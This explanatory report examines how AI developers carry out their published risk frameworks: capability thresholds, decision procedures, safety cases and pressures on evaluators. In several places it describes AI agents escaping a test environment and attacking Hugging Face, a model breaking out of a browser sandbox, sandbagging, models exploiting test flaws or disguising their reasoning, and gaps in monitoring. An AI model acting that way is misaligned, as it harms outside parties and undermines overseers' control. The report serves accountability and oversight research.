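# How AI companies carry out their published risk frameworks, and how outsiders can check

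## What is a published AI risk framework, and what would it mean for one to work?

A risk framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will identify, measure and limit the severe harms that its most capable models might cause. Companies also call it a safety framework, a scaling policy or a preparedness framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, and four more did so later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) counts twelve published frameworks as of December 2025.

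Most published AI risk frameworks rest on a conditional promise. The company names an ability that would worry it, tests new models for that ability, and commits to certain precautions if a model turns out to have it. Whether this promise governs what the company does depends partly on how the framework is structured.

### The parts of a framework

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on these frameworks lists five components. The Forum is the developers' industry body, so the list shows what the companies think belongs in a framework.

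A framework begins with risk categories, the kinds of harm the company will watch for. Most frameworks include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For each category, the company sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model without added protection would pose an unacceptable risk. Evaluations test whether a model has reached that threshold. If it has, the company must apply safeguards, which include limiting who may use the model, monitoring what it does, and protecting its weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run. The framework also sets rules on who decides, who oversees the decision and how the company may change the document.

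Not every framework has every part. By METR's count, nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development. All twelve address accountability and updates to the policy. The provisions some companies leave out are the ones most likely to cost them money. The Forum's brief, written when only a handful of frameworks existed, describes all of them as including a commitment to restrict development and deployment.

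A single threshold shows how the parts fit together. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks cybersecurity as one of three risk categories and gives it two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- with suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help;
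- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when a person gives it only a general goal.

At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse to release a model externally, and safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions) to use it on a large scale inside the company. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate to that level.

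On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra also did well on that test, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026). It decided to limit the most advanced cyber functions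 at first to a small group of testers.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, held back larger runs until 28 August, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this met the requirement to halt further development depends partly on when Astra reached the threshold. If it did so only on the day of its designation, OpenAI had by then described safeguards that it judged sufficient, so the rule restricted little. But OpenAI writes in a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. By that practice, the date would be 7 August, and reduced work continued for more than three weeks afterward. The framework's wording does not settle which date counts, and it defines the capabilities that trigger the rule much more precisely than the work the company must then stop.

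### The frameworks in force in December 2026

METR's list is a year old, and at least two companies on it have published something new since. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. It has since amended the policy again, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI added its second document in May 2026. It is also rewriting the first, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but version 2 still appears to be in force. For the other companies, the table gives what METR recorded in December 2025, and some may have revised their frameworks since.

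| Company | Framework | Version | Main risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025; rewrite under way | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | Published 28 May 2026 | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.0, 24 February 2026, amended by August 2026 | Misalignment, automated AI research, biological and chemical weapons |
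| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0 (METR, December 2025) | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research, misalignment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | No number given (METR, December 2025) | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | No number given (METR, December 2025) | CBRN, cyber operations, advanced autonomy |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | No number given (METR, December 2025) | Malicious use, loss of control |
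| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | No number given (METR, December 2025) | CBRN, cyber operations, automated AI research |

Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA make up the rest of METR's twelve. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for its safety work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows that the company retired a completed goal as late as 19 October.

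The frameworks have similar titles but quite different levels of commitment. In the passages that METR quotes, Meta commits to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk, while xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI uses a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework, according to a Russian-language news report, *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* ("OpenAI has disbanded its team for extreme AI risks"), and OpenAI's own pages. (Microsoft also has a Frontier Governance Framework.) When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer document on 28 May, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It said that the new framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory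 obligations, which come from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's own policy, and the Frontier Governance Framework explains to regulators how the company meets their requirements. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework uses a much lower threshold of a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. It also adds harmful manipulation as a category, though OpenAI calls its approach to that category exploratory.

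The highest of the newer document's three tiers for cyberattacks repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, but omits the instruction to halt development. Instead, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels until further measures bring that risk down. If a model is within those levels, OpenAI may develop it further and use it internally. Someone who reads only the regulatory document would therefore miss the strictest rule OpenAI has published on the subject.

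### The document, the people and the procedure

People often use "the framework" to mean one of three things. It can mean the text, or the staff who administer it by running tests, writing up results and advising on safeguards. It can also mean the binding procedure that a company must complete before a model can go forward.

Each can change without the others changing. OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and gave senior staff in other teams responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Engadget in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The text of the Preparedness Framework did not change. The Frontier Governance Framework, published two months earlier, lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it.

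OpenAI's procedure has also changed, in this case before the text of its framework did. In September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and that it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it described a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use and from there to public release. It added that its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises the leadership under the framework, "may" review these determinations. On this account, the group's involvement is optional, though the safety review itself is required. An outsider who wants to know whether a framework is in force has to ask about details like this, because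 the existence of a written framework and a team does not show that it is.

### Working and nominal frameworks

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977) that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects it. A policy or a specialised department brings legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not it helps with the work. Where the structure would get in the way of the work, the organisation lets its practice diverge from the structure, discourages close inspection and relies on everybody's good faith. This is called decoupling, and it can happen even when the people who wrote the policy believe in it completely.

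Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell refined the idea in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) by distinguishing two gaps. There is a gap between policy and practice when an organisation adopts a rule but does not follow it. There is a gap between means and ends when the organisation follows the rule but the rule does little to achieve its purpose. They expected the second gap to become more common as outside pressure forces organisations to carry out the policies they have adopted.

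A framework works if it changes what the company does when the framework's conditions are met. It is nominal if the company publishes and cites it but it changes no decisions. This distinction concerns only the first gap, since a framework can change decisions and still fail to make anyone safer.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates what the first gap could look like. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models acting on their own through a series of steps) escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had assured the public its testing was strictly controlled and constantly overseen, while ignoring or missing signs that agents were getting out. OpenAI replies that it has made an extensive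 and transparent effort to address such activity, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that no court has ruled. The claim as reported also concerns public assurances rather than a particular clause of the Preparedness Framework, so the case shows how a company could disregard its stated rules but doesn't prove that OpenAI did.

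The same incident can also illustrate the second gap. The Preparedness Framework ties its safeguards against misuse to external release, and its safeguards against misalignment to large-scale internal deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, which is arguably neither. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. It also acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring did not then cover every run in which a model used tools, and that it needs an approach extending beyond the current framework. A company could therefore have met every requirement attached to deployment and still had this happen. That is an inference from the text, and OpenAI has not presented the attack as a case of faithful compliance. If California proves its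 allegations, part of the failure belongs under the first gap.

Outsiders can hope to detect a gap between policy and practice because the policy is public and the company's conduct shows up in release dates, announced pauses and system cards, the reports that companies publish with their models. But the policy has to require something definite. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads Anthropic's current policy as a plan built on flexibility and trust, which the company can alter at any time. If he is right, an outsider might find no breach because the policy requires so little. To show that a framework worked, a change in conduct also has to come from the framework and not from something else. OpenAI's two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face attack as well as the first signs about Astra, so it is weak evidence that the threshold had any effect. OpenAI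 also imposed extra monitoring on all of Astra's tool use once it had determined on 7 August that the model might be Critical. That is better evidence, though it relies on OpenAI's own account.

To judge whether a framework achieves its purpose, an outsider needs evidence that the tests can detect dangerous abilities and that the safeguards hold. Checking whether the company followed its own rules is not enough. A model may score low because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. By METR's count, only seven of the twelve frameworks include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

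Safeguards raise the same difficulty. In OpenAI's test of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but about one attempt in twelve still got past this layer, and the figure does not show how well the other layers would hold up against a skilled attacker with plenty of time. Outsiders also can't judge the safeguards by waiting to see whether harm occurs. The harms in question are meant to be so rare that several years without an incident could mean that the safeguards are good, that they are poor, or that nobody has tried to get past them.

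## Who carries out a framework, and how is a decision made?

People inside a company judge its tests and safeguards, and decide whether a model goes ahead, before outsiders can assess them. Knowing who can stop a model, who can only advise, and what they have to put in writing explains more about how they decide than their job titles do. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their procedures in enough detail for readers to follow a model through them.

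### From test to release at OpenAI

OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to every frontier model it plans to release. The framework also covers agents for internal use that are substantially more capable than earlier systems, and changes to an existing model that make earlier reports on it out of date. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

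This group is made up of leaders from across OpenAI, whom the framework does not name. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the members for one-year terms and also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs.

OpenAI's procedure begins with automated tests called scalable evaluations. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have the dangerous ability being tested. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety, according to a company spokesperson quoted in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson also denied the Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded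 its Preparedness team.

The group then determines whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. Test scores alone do not settle this, because the group also weighs other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. If the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which might involve attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or an outside evaluator. The framework lists the group's options only as examples, but dismissing a score above the indicative threshold without further study is not among them.

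If the model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare a second document, the Safeguards Report. In it, they list the ways severe harm could occur, match each to the safeguards against it, and give evidence of how well those safeguards work. They must also assess the remaining risk and note any limits to their information. Staff can reuse safeguards from earlier releases, and OpenAI expects most releases to need few new ones.

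The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. It can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or different conditions of release. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. The group only advises at this step, and the chief executive or the designated person makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. They can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's word, by withholding its advice to hold up a release.

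The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, ranks above the leadership. OpenAI (2025) said in a progress report on its voluntary commitments that the committee oversees major model releases. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports from the leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But the framework does not require the committee's approval before a release, so a model can reach the public before the committee has reviewed the decision, though nothing prevents the committee from intervening earlier.

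OpenAI keeps a record of the reports, the Safety Advisory Group's decision and its reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For major releases, OpenAI publishes an account of the tests, their results and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI also describes the safeguards. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chief executive followed or overruled it.

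### What OpenAI added in autumn 2026

Most of this procedure is about release, but the serious incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing. OpenAI responded with checks that apply earlier in a model's development.

It began in August with an alert procedure, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes. Automated classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after a concern emerges. An alert suggesting that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes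 that it was a false alarm.

To block a release, the Safety Advisory Group has to persuade the leadership that the model should not go ahead. Under the alert procedure, the activity stops unless somebody can show that the alert was mistaken, and the people expected to stop it are much closer to the work. The procedure covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If both 30-minute periods run their full length, an agent could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, which is slow for software that can act in seconds.

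The second addition was the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries, and OpenAI mentions aviation and nuclear power as examples. Unlike a list of precautions, a safety case must include an argument that the precautions are enough.

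Suppose OpenAI wants to continue a training run in which a model practises breaking into computers. The safety case might claim that the model will not reach any outside system during the run. The supporting arguments could be that the sandbox (the closed environment in which the model works) will contain the model, and that monitors will stop the run if the sandbox fails. Evidence for the first argument might come from using an earlier copy of the model to attack the sandbox, and evidence for the second from the share of staged violations that the monitors caught. A reviewer could then object to a particular step, for example by pointing out that the earlier copy was weaker than the model the run will produce.

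OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September supply material for such an argument. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the proposals under alignment training, containment and monitoring:

- Developers should clean the training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their test environments, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They should also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it.
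- They should attack their own sandboxes and research infrastructure repeatedly, using copies of the model from the training run itself.
- They should monitor agents live, with a system that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the affected run. They should also store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.

The automatic pause would remove the delay in the August procedure. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. They are also less firm than they appear, because OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts the measures would be enough, but thinks fully implementing them would put developers "miles ahead" of where they are.

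OpenAI's restart of training on 1 October, three days after it published the guidelines, was an early test of the new practice. The company had halted training after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Jaspreet Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* attributes the restart to tighter security controls and a bar on internet access for frontier training, and does not mention a safety case. OpenAI may have prepared one, but the report is not evidence that it had to.

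The third addition is the safety review between research and internal deployment, and again between internal and external deployment. In its post of 18 November, OpenAI writes that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee.

This wording changes little for the committee, because the Preparedness Framework already allows it to review decisions without requiring it to. The change is large for the advisory group. The framework makes the group responsible for reviewing the relevant reports for every deployment within the framework's scope, but under the November post's wording, that review may or may not happen.

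The framework covers only some internal deployments, so for internal deployment "may" could refer to the many steps that the group never had to review, and the stage reviews would then add a new check. The post also uses "may" for external deployment, where the framework requires the group to review every new frontier model. OpenAI may have written the blog post less carefully than it would a policy. The post does not amend the framework, which has its own procedure for changes, starting with a recommendation from the advisory group. Until OpenAI publishes its new version, the framework's stricter wording is the one to hold the company to, though the post may better describe what the company does.

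### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July) organises decisions around a document called the Risk Report. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. It covers all of its publicly deployed models, and some internal ones if they pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report. They then ask colleagues to point out weak methods, gaps and missing evidence, and usually consult trusted outsiders as well. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it should affect the development and release of models.

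The officer has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. The officer's listed duties include approving the relevant development and deployment decisions, so on a plain reading a model needs the agreement of both the officer and the chief executive. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and oversees whether it has enough resources. Combining these duties in one person makes the officer well informed and able to act quickly, but it also means that a great deal depends on who holds the post.

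After the decision, the chief executive and the officer send the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects some of Anthropic's directors. The policy ordinarily requires only that the board and the Trust be informed. But both must approve the report if a major reason for going ahead is a marginal risk analysis, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models create anyway.

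The exception applies to the kind of reasoning that a company under competitive pressure would find most tempting. Its weakness is that the chief executive and the officer will normally be the first to judge whether the argument played a "major role". However, according to Anthropic's record of changes, since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers.

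Anthropic also gives many employees the chance to notice a misleading report. At least 200 receive the complete text, and staff with ordinary clearance receive a minimally redacted version. In the public version, Anthropic discloses each redaction and tries to give a brief reason for it.

### Google DeepMind and the others

Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework listed several, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council, which could approve the plan for responding to a model that reached an early-warning level. A model that had reached one of the company's capability thresholds could be generally released only if one of these committees found its safety case adequate. More than a year later, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training.

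Google DeepMind (2025), describing a later version of its framework, adds that its assessments include an explicit determination of whether the risk is acceptable. This is useful because somebody has to commit to a conclusion, although it is harder for an outsider to know who that was when a committee decides. Version 3.1, of April 2026, introduced a further set of "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

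| Company | Who can stop a release | Who can overrule them | What staff must write down | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designated person; the Safety Advisory Group only recommends | The board | Capabilities Report; Safeguards Report for a model that crosses a threshold; the group's decision and reasons | Tests, results and reasons for release; safeguards for models above High |
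| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust can each refuse approval when marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise they are informed | Risk Report and internal comments on it | Redacted Risk Report every three to six months; separate analysis of a significantly more capable model |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils (2025 text) | Nobody named (2025 text) | Risk assessment with a finding on acceptability; safety case for a model at a threshold | The framework, and model cards for individual models |

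The table shows written powers, which can differ from powers in practice. A company's board can normally overrule its chief executive whether or not a safety policy says so, so Anthropic's directors are probably less limited than their row suggests. OpenAI's board may be more limited than its row suggests, because it can reverse a decision only if it learns of the problem in time.

Meta, Microsoft and xAI gave less detail in the frameworks they published in 2025. Microsoft leaves the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. Meta says a leadership team can approve a model or ask for more work on it, but does not specify which posts are on the team. xAI planned to appoint "risk owners" for particular dangers, but named no person or body with the power to block a release. METR counted twelve frameworks, and all of them address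 accountability, though evidently in very different ways.

### One decision: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and found that it had reached the company's CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. Both thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts otherwise needed to create new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model meets the CB-2 threshold if it would let this team complete work that, with only the AI of 2023, would have required recruiting one of perhaps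 a few hundred leading specialists.

The two findings have different consequences. For CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, known as ASL-3. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, and security measures for the model's weights. Finding that another model has reached this level therefore adds relatively little to what the company must do. At CB-2, it would have to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers. Anthropic recommends stronger security for the whole industry, at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND, but does not promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations alone. Even a finding that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-2 would not by itself have barred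 its release.

The negative finding on CB-2 is thus the one that saved Anthropic work, and it is also the harder one to check. A reader can follow the decision only part of the way:

| Step | What a reader can see | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the thresholds | The definitions, in the policy | How Anthropic applies terms such as "significantly help" to a borderline case |
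| Testing the model | The tests and results that the system card reports | That the testers drew out the model's full ability and left out nothing important |
| Reaching a finding | The conclusion: CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached | How much the experts disagreed, and how they weighed conflicting evidence |
| Applying safeguards | The types of protection; users can also test some refusals themselves | The security of the weights, and how well the classifiers resist a skilled attacker |
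| Approving the release | The policy's rule that the Responsible Scaling Officer approves such decisions | That the officer examined the evidence independently before agreeing |

Anthropic had published a Risk Report in August, before it released Opus 5.5, and does not produce a new one for every model. Between reports, the policy requires a published analysis at release only if Anthropic determines that the new model is significantly more capable than every model it has already analysed publicly. The fuller procedure, in which internal critics comment on a draft and the board and the Trust receive their comments, is part of producing a Risk Report. The Trust may have learned about Opus 5.5 earlier from regular briefings, but the next report was not due until between November 2026 and February 2027, at least two months after customers had begun using the model.

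## What encourages or discourages staff from applying the rules?

All these procedures depend on someone inside the company recording what a test found. If an evaluator concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, colleagues may have to build new safeguards, postpone a release or stop a training run.

Pressure is more likely to affect evaluators' judgement than to make them falsify a result, which few would do. A framework leaves them to decide whether a test was sound, whether a score just below the threshold deserves further study, and how long to keep looking for an ability that the model did not show at first. They can make each of these choices in the convenient direction without lying, and perhaps without noticing.

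### Release dates and competition

A release date limits how long evaluators can search for a dangerous ability. Once the date is set, evaluators who want another week of testing also have to justify holding everyone else up, and they have to do so before they know what they would find.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. One person told the paper that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its Preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but the company was rethinking how it ran them.

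In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside testers days for work that had once taken months. Testers had six months to examine GPT-4, released in 2023, while some had less than a week for the o3 model. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Its reply is partly convincing, since a company can automate much of its routine testing. But automation probably does less to shorten an open-ended search for dangerous abilities, and one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work.

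*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation carried by DT Next in September 2026, gives more direct evidence. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no security measures in response. A spokesperson said that OpenAI took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but conceded that it needed to improve its security faster.

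The emails were about monitoring rather than a capability threshold, and better monitoring might not have prevented the attack. They are still stronger evidence than the earlier reports, because the Times saw the emails and the executives themselves gave the release date as their reason.

Competition makes it harder to delay a release. An evaluator may believe that a delay would send customers to a rival with weaker safeguards, so letting a doubtful result pass can seem more responsible. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. Jasmine Wang, then on OpenAI's safety team, guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of the staff at frontier laboratories, in a post quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. The signatories asked the US government to set the pace, which suggests that they did not expect any one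 company to slow down alone.

### Equity, computing power and careers

AI companies pay staff partly in shares, so a delay that hurts the company also costs its employees money. Equity once gave OpenAI more direct leverage over departing employees. Vox reported in May 2024 that it asked them to sign a promise never to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that April, gave up his equity to remain free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

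Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released former staff from the agreements. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited OpenAI for the change but warned that staff might still fear being "fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the company's earlier non-disclosure agreements, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024).

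The non-disparagement terms applied only when people left, but they could also weaken an employee's position while they still worked there. Somebody who loses an internal argument can normally threaten to resign and publicly explain why. The threat is much less believable if carrying it out could cost them most of their savings.

Evaluators also need computing power, and executives must weigh evaluators' requests for it against those of product teams. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to Superalignment, a team researching how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike,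 who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he left that it had been "struggling for compute".

The team itself could not easily tell whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had explained whether it meant 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. In August 2024 Altman described the pledge as at least 20% for safety efforts across the whole company, which covers much more than one team's research. Superalignment did not run threshold tests, so its experience is only indirect evidence about the people who do. But if a team with a public pledge could not get chips, evaluators without one have little reason to expect better access.

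Reporting lines affect who reads a finding first. OpenAI has placed safety inside its research organisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argues that this lets safety staff influence a model from the start, while critics say it leaves them with less power to delay a product, according to The Next Web. The manager who reviews an evaluator's draft may therefore also be responsible for the model's progress. Members of the Safety Advisory Group face similar pressure, since a member who often recommends against release relies on the chief executive for another term.

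The evidence about promotion is thinner and comes mostly from people who left. Researchers build careers on published work, and Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. He also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. When Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, resigned in October 2024, he wrote that the company had placed increasingly tight limits on what he could say in published research (Fortune, 2024). In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from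 three different employees this week*. Cases like these cannot show how often a difficult finding harms a career, because an employee who reported one and was then promoted would have little reason to tell a journalist.

### What interviews with AI ethics staff found

Academic research on this question is mostly about an older group, the staff whom technology companies hire to apply ethical principles to their products. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 of these staff and found decoupling, meaning that companies had adopted ethics policies that often did not change what product teams did.

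The interviewees described three obstacles. Their companies organised work around product launches, which left little room to address ethical problems. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethical harm is hard to measure. The companies also reorganised often, so ethics staff lost the contacts and knowledge they relied on. Because the companies had not made ethics a routine part of development, people who raised ethical problems took a considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

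Launch pressure also affects framework staff, as the reports about GPT-4o and o3 suggest. The difficulty of measurement is less of a problem for them, because they have test scores and written thresholds. But a score below the threshold gives managers a reason to proceed, and an evaluator who distrusts the score has only their own judgement to argue from.

Framework staff probably also face less personal risk. An ethics specialist who objects to a product is often volunteering an opinion, while a framework requires evaluators to report what they find and decision-makers to consider the report. This protects staff only to the extent that managers treat an unwelcome report as part of the job, and the study cannot show whether they do. Its 25 interviews, which had no comparison group, can explain how these pressures work but not how common they are, least of all at companies that had no risk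 frameworks when the interviews took place.

### Reporting a breach from inside

An evaluator whose manager ignores a finding needs another way to report it. Under the Preparedness Framework, any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports. In Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the company also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee.

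The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy let staff anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer if they thought the company had broken its rules. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to provide a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. The route to the board matters because the officer approves the relevant releases, so a complaint that a release broke the policy may well be a complaint about the officer. Anthropic also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop former employees from raising safety concerns.

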